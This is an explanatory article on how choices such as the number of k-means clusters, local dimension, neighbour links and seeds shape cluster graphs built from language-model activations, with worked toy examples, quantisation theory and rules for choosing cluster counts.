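# How the number of clusters, the local dimension and the neighbourhood graph affect cluster analyses of language-model activations

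## What is a cluster graph of activations, and what must the researcher choose?

A cluster graph of activations represents the internal states of a language model. Each node is a group of similar states, and each edge joins two groups that the researcher judges to be related, usually because they lie close together. Researchers use these graphs to study how a model organises what it has learned, and they report properties of the graph, such as the number of separate pieces or closed loops, as findings about the model. But the graph also depends on how many groups the researcher chooses to make, how many dimensions to keep within each group, and how many neighbours to link.

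A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes every token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 3,072 numbers, so each activation is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. A token's activation also depends on the surrounding text, so the word "bank" has different activations in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans.

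Nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of points in 3,072 dimensions, so researchers need a summary. One popular approach looks for single directions that have the same meaning everywhere in the space. Clustering instead starts from the idea that activations fill the space unevenly, bunch together by meaning, and vary mostly along a few directions within each bunch. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found these patterns, and fits thousands of regions to the activations of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One of the Llama regions covers text about several film genres, and another covers the word "National" in various contexts.

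Nearby regions also seem to be related to some extent, so a link between neighbouring clusters is a weak hint that they belong together. Shafran and colleagues found the three nearest neighbours of each of 670 regions and had GPT-5-mini judge how many shared the region's theme. At least one did for 61% of regions, and all three did for 20%.

### Building the graph

Building a cluster graph of activations takes six steps. In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, Javidnia (2026) used all six to build an "atlas" of Llama 3.2 3B.

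The researcher first runs the model on some text and stores activations from one layer. Javidnia kept every eighth token and stored about 200,000 activations from Wikipedia articles, web pages and computer code.

Next comes the clustering, usually by k-means, a method that takes its name from a 1967 paper by James MacQueen. The researcher fixes the cluster count C. The method then looks for C centroids, and an assignment of every activation to one of them, that make this total small:

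J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m(xᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ is the i-th activation and m(xᵢ) is the centroid of its cluster, so J adds up the squared distances from the activations to their centroids. The method starts from C provisional centroids and alternates two steps:

1. Put each activation in the cluster whose centroid is nearest.
2. Move each centroid to the mean of the activations now in its cluster.

Neither step can raise J. Assigning each activation to its nearest centroid makes its term in J as small as possible, and the mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to a cluster's members. The method stops when the assignments stop changing. Neither step can then lower J, but a quite different grouping might still have a lower J.

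K-means returns C clusters from any data with at least C distinct points, whether or not the data contain clumps. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applied k-means and HDBSCAN to activations from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, averaged over each sentence of the model's reasoning. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense patches and leaves the remaining points unassigned, set aside 77.1% of the sentences as noise. The main analysis used k-means with 12 clusters, in part because k-means gives every sentence a cluster. That is sensible if every sentence needs a label, but it assigns clusters to the many sentences that HDBSCAN treated as noise.

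The third step uses principal component analysis to describe the variation inside each cluster. The researcher subtracts the centroid, finds the direction along which the cluster's activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the principal components. Keeping the first r of them gives a flat r-dimensional patch through the centroid, and r is the local dimension. Robinett, Madejski and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-based Manifold Representations for Interpretable Riemannian Machine Learning*, start from the same kind of flat patches in data unrelated to language models, including gene-activity measurements from blood-forming cells. In geometry, the local descriptions are called charts and the linked collection is called an atlas, terms Javidnia also uses.

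Then the researcher measures the distances between centroids and links each centroid to its k nearest, which gives the candidate edges. Some of these edges join clusters with hardly any activations near their shared border, which leaves too little data to compare the clusters there. To remove such edges, Javidnia collects the activations whose nearest and second-nearest centroids are the two ends of the edge, called the overlap set, and keeps the edge only if this set has at least 256 activations. An optional second filter removes edges where the fitted map from one cluster's directions to the other's shrinks some direction almost to zero.

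Finally, the researcher computes statistics. Some need only the graph, such as the size of the largest connected component and the number of independent cycles, which is E − V + P for a graph with V nodes, E edges and P connected components. Others also use the local directions, for instance to measure how well the patches of two neighbouring clusters match.

### Six points in the plane

An example with six points, small enough to work by hand, shows how much the settings can affect the result. The points are (0,0) and (0,1) on the left, (4,0) and (4,1) on the right, and (3,6) and (3,7) at the top. With C = 3, the best grouping is the three pairs, which gives J = 1.5. Their centroids are (0, 0.5), (4, 0.5) and (3, 6.5). The left and right centroids are 4 units apart, the right and top about 6.1, and the left and top about 6.7.

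With k = 1, the left and right centroids link to each other, and the top centroid links to the right one. If a link in either direction counts as an edge, the graph is a chain with the right-hand cluster in the middle. The table shows this graph, and then what happens when the researcher changes one choice at a time and keeps the other original settings.

| Settings | Edges | Separate pieces | Independent cycles |
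|---|---|---|---|
| C = 3, k = 1 | left–right, right–top | 1 | 0 |
| k = 2 | left–right, right–top, left–top | 1 | 1 |
| C = 6 | one inside each pair | 3 | 0 |
| Edge only if both ends choose each other | left–right | 2 | 0 |
| Horizontal axis in units one third as long | right–top, left–top | 1 | 0 |

The six points are the same in every row, but the graph can have one, two or three pieces, and it may or may not contain a loop. When the clusters form a chain, the middle one can be either the right-hand cluster or the top one. Someone who saw only the second row might report that these data contain a loop.

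The result also depends on where the centroids start. Suppose k-means begins with centroids at (3,6), (3,7) and (0,0). All four lower points join the third centroid, which moves to (2, 0.5). k-means then stops with the top pair split and the other two pairs merged, and J = 17, more than ten times the best value. With k = 1 the graph is again a chain of three nodes, so you can't tell from its shape that the nodes now represent different clusters.

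Each cluster here is a pair of points that differ only vertically, so it has only one principal component. In general, n points vary in at most n − 1 directions around their mean, so the local dimension r cannot usefully exceed n − 1.

### The rest of the choices

C, r and k get most of the attention, but the researcher must also choose the model layer, the text, the number of activations in the sample, and whether a point is a single token or an average over a sentence. Other choices are the distance measure, any centring or scaling of the data, the random seed and starting rule for k-means, the rule for turning links into edges, and the edge filter with its thresholds.

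The choice of distance interacts with centring and scaling. Straight-line distance depends on the lengths of the activations as well as their directions, while cosine distance depends only on direction. If the researcher first rescales every vector to length 1, both distances give the same ordering, because the squared straight-line distance between unit vectors at angle θ is 2 − 2 cos θ. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) does this for input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Centring means subtracting the overall mean from every vector. It doesn't change straight-line distances, but it moves the origin and so changes the angles. In the toy case, (0,0) has no direction, so its cosine distance to other points is undefined unless the researcher moves the origin. Scaling affects straight-line distance directly, as the last row of the table shows.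 If a few of the 3,072 coordinates have much larger values than the others, those few will largely determine which centroids count as near.

Researchers usually guard against an unlucky seed by running k-means several times and keeping the run with the lowest J. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* reports ten restarts from well-spread starting centroids, a limit of 300 iterations, and the seed itself, which is more than many papers disclose and enough for a reader to repeat the clustering. Shafran and colleagues tested how much the start can matter by training their region model three times with only the starting rule changed. The average distance between the learned centres was about 108 when the starting centres came from k-means, 144 when they were randomly chosen activations, and 72 when they were random numbers. Their model is only related to k-means, so these figures don't carry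 over directly, but they are relevant because a nearest-neighbour graph is built from the distances between centres.

Edges can also record the order in which clusters occur, rather than how close they are. In *Towards Interpretable and Inference-Optimal CoT Reasoning with Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Generation* (Zhao, Shankarampeta and colleagues, 2025), an edge records how often a token in one cluster comes directly before a token in another. The clusters group the outputs of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each activation as a few active features out of thousands. *Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) links the clusters that a model passes through from one reasoning step to the next. In the toy case, a text that visits left, top, left and right in that order would produce the edges left–top and left–right, which differs from the chain that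 k = 1 gives. Such a graph has no k to choose, but the number of edges depends partly on the length of the text, since a longer text has more chances to add one.

A node can also be a single token in its context instead of a cluster. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) links such nodes to their near neighbours and only then searches the graph for clusters. It uses susceptibilities, which are a different measurement from activations. Two papers can therefore both report a "graph" of a language model but construct it in almost entirely different ways.

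### Three ways a setting can change the result

Changing a setting can change the graph through arithmetic alone, regardless of the activations. In the toy case, going from k = 1 to k = 2 created a loop because any three clusters form a triangle at k = 2, wherever the points are. In a larger graph, if each of C centroids links to k others, there are between Ck/2 and Ck distinct candidate edges, whether the centroids come from Llama, another model or random numbers. Filtering also changes the number of loops by changing the numbers of edges and nodes. When Javidnia raised the threshold of the optional filter to its strictest level, the largest connected component went from 90 clusters and 173 edges to 59 clusters and 75 edges, so its independent cycles fell from 84 to 17 (75 − 59 + 1). Which edges fail the filter may well depend on the model, but the number of loops adds no further information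 once the numbers of edges and nodes are known.

A setting can also leave too little data in each cluster or on each edge. A sample of N activations gives each cluster N/C on average, about 1,560 in Javidnia's case, and the overlap sets can be much smaller. Estimates from small sets are noisy, and some are also consistently too high or too low. Javidnia repeatedly recomputed the shearing score of one edge, which measures disagreement between two ways of matching the local directions at its ends, with 0 for full agreement. The score averaged 0.074 on resamples of 256 activations, 0.047 on 1,024 and 0.040 on 2,736. The scatter at the smallest size was only 0.006, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The score fell by nearly half with more data, while the model and the two clusters stayed the same.

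Another of Javidnia's edges, by contrast, stays near 0.70 as the number of activations rises from 256 to 4,000. That value is puzzling because the same paper gives 0.374 as the highest score among all the usable edges, so it is hard to know how much weight to put on the comparison.

The remaining possibility is that changing the setting shows the data at another scale. With six clusters the toy graph links points inside each pair, and with three it links the pairs to each other. Neither is a mistake, and a larger sample from the same three clumps would not remove the difference. Shafran and colleagues saw something similar when they raised the number of regions from 1,000 to 32,000. A larger share of regions became narrow, holding a specific word or pattern rather than a broad theme. Gemma's regions shifted clearly towards the narrow kind, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even at 32,000.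 The number of regions alone would not have revealed this difference. The labels came from GPT-5-mini and the models differ in many ways, so the cause is unclear, but here a result that changes with the setting does seem to carry information about the model.

In the toy case, changing only the number of clusters, from three to six, raises the number of edges from two to three and replaces the links between pairs of points with links within each pair. It also leaves each cluster with a single point, so there is no principal component to fit.

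## What changes as the number of clusters grows?

A larger C always allows a better fit, whether or not the data contain groups. Suppose we keep the best C centroids and add one at an activation that isn't already on a centroid. The squared distance for that activation drops to zero, and no other activation is further from its nearest centroid than before, so J falls. The best C + 1 centroids fit at least as well as these.

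For the six points in the plane, the lowest possible J is about 66.8 with one cluster, 17.5 with two, 1.5 with three, 1.0 with four, 0.5 with five and 0 with six. J falls steeply up to three clusters because the points form three pairs, and some rules for choosing C are based on where the steep fall ends. J keeps falling beyond three clusters because the two points in each pair are close together but not identical. A low J is therefore not evidence that the activations contain C groups.

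### How fast the error falls

Suppose the data lie evenly along a line of length 1. The best C clusters are equal intervals of length 1/C, and the mean squared distance to the middle of an interval is 1/(12C²), so doubling C divides the error by four. On a square with sides of length 1, the clusters can be small squares with sides 1/√C, and doubling C only divides the error by two. In m dimensions the small cubes have sides C^(−1/m), which gives

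mean squared error = (m/12) · C^(−2/m)

With a grid of cubic clusters, the error falls at the best possible rate in every dimension as the number of clusters grows, according to *Quadratic optimal functional quantization of stochastic processes and numerical applications* (2007). Better cluster shapes reduce the error only by a constant factor.

The data don't have to be evenly spread. Zador's theorem gives the same power of C for almost any smooth density when C is large, and the density affects only the constant. Here m is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a point can move without leaving the data. A curve that winds through all 3,072 dimensions of Llama's activation space still has m = 1. Unlike the local dimension r, which the researcher chooses, m is a property of the data. In *Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats*, Canas, Poggio and Rosasco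 (2012) derived error bounds for k-means that depend on m, not the dimension of the surrounding space. *Representation Gap* (2026) cites a 2001 result by Gruber to the same effect.

| Intrinsic dimension m | Error left after four times as many clusters | Increase in C that halves typical distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2 times |
| 2 | 25% | 4 times |
| 5 | 57% | 32 times |
| 10 | 76% | 1,024 times |
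| 20 | 87% | about 1 million times |

When the local dimension m is 10, going from 64 to 256 clusters multiplies the mean squared error by 4^(−0.2), or about 0.76. Typical distances scale with the square root of this error, so they fall only to about 87% of their previous values. Dividing distances by s takes about s^m times as many centroids, a rule that *Asymptotic quantization on Riemannian manifolds via covering growth estimates* (2024) links to the curse of dimensionality. Halving the distances obtained with 64 clusters would therefore take 65,536 clusters, and Javidnia's 200,000 activations would average about three per cluster.

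The law holds in the limit of large C and can be inaccurate when there are few clusters. *Provably Near-Optimal PQ in the Extended Zador Model* (2026) describes one way this happens in product quantisation, a compression method that clusters short segments of each vector separately. If the data gain an extra coordinate whose variance is no larger than the current error per coordinate, the best clustering doesn't divide the data along it, and the error per coordinate doesn't rise. Zador's formula counts every dimension, however small its variance. Activations probably have many low-variance directions, so the m that fits a small C may be lower than the m that fits a very large one.

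The power law can be checked against data from Shafran and colleagues, who measured the error of plain k-means on 10 million activations from Wikipedia text, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 clusters. At layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, the mean squared error per coordinate was 1.530, 1.265 and 1.104, respectively. Fitting the law to the first two figures predicts 1.114 for the third, an error of less than 1%. Predictions made the same way for Gemma's layer 18 and layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B are within about 1.5% of the measured values. The fitted values of m for the three layers are about 21, 28 and 26, respectively. Three points per layer are too few to treat these as measurements of intrinsic dimension, but they suggest that m = 10 is an optimistic example. At m = 21, halving typical distances would take about two million times as many clusters.

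### Where the centroids go, and how much data each one gets

You might expect k-means to place centroids in proportion to the data, so that a region with ten times as many activations gets ten times as many centroids. It gives such a region somewhat fewer. Write p for the density of activations at some place and λ for the density of centroids there. Clusters at that place are about λ^(−1/m) wide, so it contributes about p · λ^(−2/m) to the error. Moving a centroid from one place to another stops helping when an extra centroid would save the same amount everywhere. That saving is proportional to p · λ^(−2/m − 1), and setting it equal everywhere gives

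λ ∝ p^(m/(m+2))

On a line, where m = 1, the density of centroids is proportional to only the cube root of the density of activations. With m = 10, a region that is ten times as dense gets about 6.8 times as many centroids, and with m = 25 about 8.4 times. Sparse regions get more centroids than their share of the activations because J uses squared distances, so a few activations far from any centroid can add as much to J as many activations close to one. At the optimum every cluster contributes about the same amount to J, but with m = 10 a cluster in the denser region holds about 1.5 times as many activations.

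So even if a tenth of the nodes in a cluster graph concern computer code, the share of tokens that do may be different. The formula also assumes that m is the same everywhere. If it isn't, kinds of text that vary in more ways would take still more of the centroids.

The average number of activations per cluster, N/C, shrinks as C grows. With 200,000 activations, 64 clusters hold 3,125 each on average, 256 hold about 780, and 1,024 hold about 195. Edges run out of activations even sooner. At C = 1,024, two average clusters together hold about 390 activations, and the edge between them would reach Javidnia's minimum of 256 only if about two-thirds of these had the other cluster's centroid as their second-nearest. Raising C without enlarging the sample will therefore remove edges from the graph for lack of data.

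When there is too little data, adding clusters can also make the fit worse on new activations, even though J on the original sample goes down. Canas and colleagues give an example with two sample points on a sphere of radius 1 in about 100 dimensions, where random points are nearly at right angles to each other. With C = 2, each sample point is its own centroid, so J is zero, but a new point is nearly at right angles to both and its squared distance to either is about 2. With C = 1, the centroid lies halfway between the sample points, and its squared distance to a new point is about 1.5.

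They saw the same pattern with more realistic samples. They drew training sets of four sizes from a 19-dimensional sphere, ran k-means 20 times for each number of clusters C, and measured the error of the best run on a large set of new points. As C grew, the error fell sharply and then rose for small training sets, but kept falling for larger ones. Images of handwritten digits gave similar results. The k-means errors that Shafran and colleagues measured on Wikipedia text were still falling at 32,000 clusters, so they seem to have had enough data to keep the error from rising.

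### Broad and narrow regions in Gemma and Llama

Shafran and colleagues' region model is a mixture of factor analysers. Each region is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre and its own few directions of variation, plus independent noise in every coordinate. The probability that an activation belongs to a region depends on its distance from the region's centre and on the region's shape and overall weight. Training adjusts the centres and directions together to make the observed activations as likely as possible.

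They trained 12 of these mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions at each of layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large public collection of text. That is about 100,000 activations per region in the smallest mixtures and 3,125 in the largest, which is as many as each of 64 clusters would have in Javidnia's sample. They gave every region 10 directions, as a compromise between detail and the computing resources required. Their appendix on training includes no tests of other numbers of directions and no explanation of the three numbers of regions.

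To find out what the regions contain, they sampled regions from every mixture and gave GPT-5-mini 25 highly likely text snippets for each. (The paper reports both 250 regions per mixture and 600 in total, which can't both be right for 12 mixtures.) A region counted as narrow if the snippets shared the same token or a repeated phrase or structure, and as broad if they had a clear theme but a range of tokens. Three non-expert annotators labelled 29 of the regions and agreed perfectly with each other and with GPT-5-mini. This is reassuring, but the task was close to mechanical because the instructions told annotators to check whether the highlighted token was always the same.

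The share of narrow regions should increase somewhat in any model as C grows, because smaller regions have room for less variety, but it increased much more in Gemma than in Llama. When C rose from 1,000 to 32,000, 78% of the k-means error remained at Gemma's later layer and 77% at Llama's, so the clusters shrank by about the same proportion in both. This is evidence against the explanation that the same increase in C divided Gemma's activations more finely. Shafran and colleagues suggest that Gemma's activations group mainly by token and Llama's more by meaning, perhaps because of differences in normalisation and attention.

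The shares are percentages of regions, not of text, so the narrow share can rise even if no broad region breaks up. For example, if half of 100 regions are narrow and each narrow region splits into four while the broad ones stay the same, 200 of the resulting 250 regions are narrow, and the narrow share has risen from 50% to 80%. Weighting each region by the number of activations it holds would remove this problem.

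They also labelled each direction inside the regions by comparing the 12 snippets at either end and asking whether the common pattern was semantic (it would survive a paraphrase) or syntactic (it depended on features such as punctuation or capital letters). Semantic patterns became more frequent as C grew, even though the share of narrow regions also grew and narrow regions have more syntactic directions than broad ones. A plausible reason is that when a region holds a single token, its snippets differ mainly in context. These labels are much less reliable than the broad and narrow ones. On 58 directions, agreement was only 0.29 between human annotators and 0.44 between GPT-5-mini and the humans, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

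The local directions also affect how much a larger C improves the fit. At Gemma's layer 6, a mixture with 1,000 regions had an error of 1.098, about the same as k-means with 32,000 centroids. Ten directions per region therefore improved the fit about as much as using 32 times as many clusters. The mixture's error fell to 0.896 with 8,000 regions and 0.800 with 32,000. Shafran and colleagues read the smaller second drop as diminishing returns, but a power law would also give a smaller second drop, because C grew eightfold in the first step and only fourfold in the second. The slowdown does look real at layer 18, where the mixture's error fell by about 5% per doubling of C in the first step and about 2% in the second, while the k-means error kept falling by about 5%.

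Larger mixtures fit better but had no consistent advantage for steering, which means changing an activation to push the model's output towards a topic. The researchers moved activations part of the way to a region's centre while the model continued the phrase "I think that". GPT-4o-mini then scored the results for fluency and for how well they matched the region's description. The researchers' explanation is that extra regions mostly divide broad concepts into more specific ones, which are just as easy to describe.

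The number of regions needed can also depend on the information being sought. Another experiment tried to locate specific information in the activations and tested the result by altering those activations. For facts about places, such as the continent or the language, a single region did as well as a mixture of 25 or 50. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, a single region reached 35.0% accuracy in Gemma, while a mixture of 100 or 250 regions reached 80.2%. In Llama the figures were 34.8% and 70.5%. The mixture scores are the best over several settings, which inflates them a little, but not enough to explain gaps this large.

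### Comparisons that survive a split

Some results hardly change with C even though the clusters themselves do. Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoTrace*, clustered the activations of two Microsoft models, Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, while the models wrote out solutions to reasoning problems. One of these was the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The main analysis applied k-means with 50 clusters to layer 17. For each response they then worked out what fraction of its tokens fell into each cluster, and they compared two responses with fractions f and g by

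D(f, g) = Σᵢ (fᵢ − gᵢ)² / (fᵢ + gᵢ)

D is 0 if the fractions are identical and 2 if the responses have no cluster in common. Comparing every pair of responses, with 100 from each model, gives a 200 × 200 table of dissimilarities. They repeated the procedure with 5, 30, 50 and 100 clusters and correlated the tables. The tables for 30, 50 and 100 clusters were highly correlated with one another, and the correlation between those for 50 and 100 was above 0.98.

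The formula for D largely explains this. Suppose 30% of one response's tokens and 10% of another's fall into some cluster, which contributes 0.2²/0.4 = 0.1 to D. If the cluster is split so that half of each response's tokens in it go to each part, the parts contribute 0.1²/0.2 = 0.05 each, which still adds up to 0.1. More generally, a split that is unrelated to the difference between the responses, and so divides both in the same proportions, does not change D.

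Other splits can only increase D. If the first response puts 25% in one part and 5% in the other, while the second puts 2% and 8%, the contribution roughly doubles to 0.20. This change in D is informative because the larger C has separated two kinds of token that the responses use differently. In practice, k-means with 100 clusters starts again and can draw every boundary differently than it did with 50, but the argument still roughly applies when the new clusters are mostly pieces of the old ones.

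Even a correlation of 0.98 is weak evidence that any particular cluster is meaningful. The 200 responses fall into a few distinct groups, because Phi-4-Reasoning's were much alike and Phi-4's were divided between trying many routes and guessing one. Any clustering that separates those groups will produce a similar table, so the comparison is robust. Lippl and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.96 when they varied the number of responses used to fit the clusters, even down to one. Correlation is also unaffected by a uniform increase in D.

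The labels of individual clusters can change with the number of clusters, C. Cluster 17 out of 50 has no fixed counterpart among 100 clusters, and if it splits, each part needs a new description. To check whether their interpretation depended on C, Lippl and colleagues had GPT-4o label clusters again at C = 100 and looked at the five most characteristic of each model. The top cluster for Phi-4-Reasoning was again about going to the nearest city next, and the top one for Phi-4 was again about trying out many routes. This supports their main contrast between the models, although the clusters that differ most between models are also the most likely to reappear when C changes. They accept that the number of clusters affects how fine the steps are, and that some of their steps might divide further. Two of their 50 clusters both concern comparing and checking routes, and a smaller C might well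 have merged them.

Fractions of tokens remain comparable as the number of clusters grows, because the fraction in a cluster is the sum of the fractions in its parts. Averages are almost as comparable, since the mean activation of a cluster is the weighted mean of the means of its parts. Counts of nodes, edges and loops can't be combined in either way. With k fixed, going from 50 to 100 clusters roughly doubles the number of candidate edges, even if the table of dissimilarities between responses is nearly the same.

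## Can the data tell us how many clusters to use?

We can find the number of clusters from the data only in favourable cases. When the data contain a few compact, well-separated groups, several rules give the right number. Activations seem to be less tidy, and on such data the rules tend to disagree, or to give answers that depend on the sample size or on the range of values the researcher tried.

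### Scoring each number of clusters

The simplest rule, which Lippl and colleagues used in AlgoTrace, is to plot J against C and look for an elbow, the point where the curve stops falling steeply. The rule assumes that separating two true groups reduces the error much more than splitting one true group, as it does for the six points in the plane.

However, a curve can look bent even when the data contain no groups. Suppose J follows the power law exactly, with m = 21, the value that fitted Gemma's layer 6. Researchers often locate the elbow by taking the point furthest from the straight line between the two ends of the curve. This point is at about 20 clusters if they try every C up to 100, and at about 125 if they try every C up to 1,000.

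In *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, Schubert (2022) asks researchers to give up the rule. He ran eight automated versions of it on artificial data with 25 groups, and their estimates of the number of groups ranged from 3 to 38. He also compared several alternatives.

The silhouette score compares each point's own cluster with the next-best one. If a is the point's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, the score is

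s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means that the point is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and a negative score means that it is closer to another cluster. The researcher picks the C with the highest average score. For the six points, the average is 0.63 with two clusters, 0.78 with three and about 0.5 with four (a point alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention). The average is highest when clusters are compact and well separated. This method can never select C = 1, because b is defined only when there is a second cluster.

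Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie proposed the gap statistic in 2001 to deal with data that have no groups. The researcher scatters random points evenly over a box the size of the data, clusters them too, and computes

Gap(C) = (average of log J on the random data) − (log J on the real data)

The rule is to choose the smallest C, which can be 1, for which adding another cluster raises the gap by no more than the noise in the random data.

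For activations, the gap keeps rising as C grows even if the data have no groups, because the data occupy fewer dimensions than the box. The J of points spread over the box's 3,072 dimensions hardly falls as C grows, whereas the J of data with m = 21 falls by about 6% each time C doubles. Lining up the box with the principal components helps if the data are flat, but not if they lie along a curved surface.

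Mixture models, such as the one Shafran and colleagues trained, allow a different approach because they give every activation a probability density. The researcher can fit mixtures with different numbers of regions to one part of the data and keep the one that makes the rest most likely. This is held-out likelihood. An alternative is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which uses all the data and charges for complexity:

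BIC = −2 ln L + p ln N

Here L is the likelihood of the data, p is the number of fitted parameters and N is the number of activations. The researcher picks the C with the lowest BIC. Both rules assume that the true groups have the same shape as the mixture's regions. If they don't, extra regions can keep improving the fit by approximating the true shapes more closely, and the chosen C will depend mostly on the amount of data.

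In Llama 3.2 3B, each extra centroid adds 3,072 parameters. With Javidnia's 200,000 activations, BIC accepts an extra centroid only if it raises ln L by more than about 18,700. With 100 million activations, the threshold is about 28,300. That is only about 1.5 times as high, but the same average improvement per activation raises ln L by 500 times as much. BIC would therefore accept many more clusters from the same layer of the same model.

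The table gives some of Schubert's results. Two numbers mean that the answer changed when he raised the largest C he tried.

| Rule | Three overlapping groups | 25 groups | Evenly spread points | One bell-shaped cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow (Kneedle version) | 3, then 5 | 8, then 10 | 4, then 5 | 4, then 6 |
| Silhouette | 3 | 21 | 4 | 3 |
| Gap statistic | 3 | varies with the seed | varies with the seed | 1 |
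| BIC, as first adapted to k-means | 3 | 25, then 100 | 9, then 25 | 1 |
| BIC, corrected version | 3 | 25 | 1 | 1 |

The corrected BIC does best, but on artificial data of a kind that suits k-means. The silhouette score gives 21 clusters, which is arguably not a mistake, because some of the 25 groups touch and the score treats touching groups as one. Schubert also sees a case for 8, because the largest structural improvement comes at the eighth cluster. Since even such simple data have three defensible answers, activations seem unlikely to have only one.

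### Clustering again and comparing

Another approach is to choose the number of clusters, C, whose clusters change least across random subsamples of the data. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes the usual procedure. For each C, the researcher draws several subsamples, clusters each one, and averages the disagreement between the results. Subsamples that are too small can destroy the structure, but if they contain nearly all the data, they will agree simply because they share most of their points. Disagreement also tends to rise with C even in data without groups, so some versions of the procedure divide it by the disagreement on scrambled data.

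The comparison needs a measure that ignores cluster numbers, since cluster 17 in one run may be cluster 4 in the next. The Rand index looks at pairs of points instead. Two partitions agree on a pair if both put it together or both keep it apart, and the index is the share of pairs on which they agree. Unrelated partitions also agree on many pairs by chance, so researchers usually report the adjusted Rand index (ARI):

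ARI = (A − E) / (T − E)

A is the number of pairs on which the partitions agree, E is the number expected if points were assigned at random to clusters of the same sizes, and T is the total number of pairs. The ARI is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for random ones.

The poor k-means solution for the six points split the top pair and merged the other two. It agrees with the three-pair partition on 10 of the 15 possible pairs of points, which gives a plain Rand index of 0.67. This overstates the match, because chance alone would give 8.4 agreements. The ARI corrects for chance and is only (10 − 8.4)/(15 − 8.4) = 0.24.

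### What a stable result means

The intuition behind stability is that with the wrong C, k-means has to choose arbitrarily which true groups to merge (if C is too small) or which one to split (if C is too large), and different samples might lead to different choices. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál showed in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* that this intuition fails for an ideal algorithm that always finds the lowest possible J.

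Their theorem concerns data for which one partition has the lowest error and every partition with nearly as low an error is nearly the same. Given a large enough sample, the ideal algorithm almost always finds a partition with nearly the lowest error, which must therefore be close to the best one. The partitions from two such samples are then close to each other, and their disagreement goes to zero as the samples grow. The argument does not require C to match the number of groups.

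For example, suppose three tight groups of about n points each sit at 0, 4 and 10 on a line. With C = 2, the algorithm has to merge two of them. Merging two groups a distance d apart adds nd²/2 to J, so merging the left and middle groups adds 8n, while merging the middle and right groups adds 18n. The algorithm will therefore merge the left and middle groups on any reasonably large sample. This makes the two-cluster solution perfectly stable, even though there are three groups.

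If the middle group is at 5 instead, either merger adds 12.5n, so the middle group joins whichever outer group happens to have fewer points in the sample. Two samples lead to the same merger about half the time. When they don't, the ARI between the partitions is about 0.1, so the average ARI is about 0.55. The comparison now correctly favours C = 3 over C = 2, but only because the spacing is exactly equal.

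If the middle group is at 4.9, clustering a sample with about 100 points per group still produces the merger with the worse objective value roughly one time in eight. With 1,000 points per group this almost never happens, so more data make the wrong number of clusters look better.

Ben-David and colleagues give a simpler case. If the data are spread evenly over an interval, cutting the interval into C equal pieces is the only best solution, so every C is stable although there are no groups. They also proved a partial converse, that the result is unstable however large the sample if the data have a symmetry that turns each best partition into a different one. They concluded that stability is a poor tool for choosing C, because real data are rarely perfectly symmetric.

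Four years later, von Luxburg took a more favourable view in her overview. She argues that stability can be informative because real k-means depends on its starting centroids. If the groups are well separated and each begins with at least one centroid, centroids tend to stay in the groups where they started. Repeated runs therefore agree when there is one centroid per group, but disagree when there is one too many, because the starting positions determine which group gets two.

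The proof so far covers only two well-separated bell-shaped groups on a line, with a starting rule that spreads the centroids out. In that case, the result is stable with two clusters, but with three the extra centroid lands in each group about half the time. She conjectures that the result holds more widely. When C is too small, she expects no general pattern. In one of her examples, k-means with C = 2 almost always merges the same two of three equally large groups. When one group holds 60% of the data, the result varies from run to run, although merging the same two groups still gives the lower error.

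This defence relies on the k-means result depending on the starting point. The usual precaution of keeping the best of several runs probably weakens the defence, because it is meant to remove that dependence. The more it does so, the closer k-means comes to the ideal algorithm, for which every C may be stable.

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from small shifts in the boundaries between clusters. These shifts move more points when a boundary runs through a dense region, as it must if it cuts a true group in half. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that the amount of data near the boundaries limits how unstable a clustering can be, so a clustering with almost no data there must be stable. But they also found stable clusterings with boundaries in dense regions, so a high ARI doesn't establish that there are gaps between the clusters.

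Scale is the larger obstacle for work on language models. Von Luxburg limits her conclusions to data with about 10 true groups, rather than 100, analysed with a similar number of clusters. The studies of activations described so far mostly use between 50 and 32,000 clusters. She also calls the question of whether data contain 100 or 105 clusters "pretty useless", and notes that when k-means breaks a long or curved group into pieces, five pieces may serve as well as seven if the researcher joins them afterwards. This argument applies less well when the researcher counts the pieces and the links between them, as in a cluster graph, instead of using the rejoined group.

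### Density instead of a number

Some methods don't require the researcher to choose C. HDBSCAN, which left most of the gpt-oss-20b sentences unassigned, first measures how far each point is from its nearest few neighbours. It treats points in sparse regions as further away from everything else, links all the points into a tree with the shortest total length, and then cuts the links from longest to shortest. Groups that persist over a wide range of cuts become clusters, and the remaining points count as noise. The researcher still chooses the number of neighbours and the minimum cluster size, which affect the number of clusters and the amount of noise.

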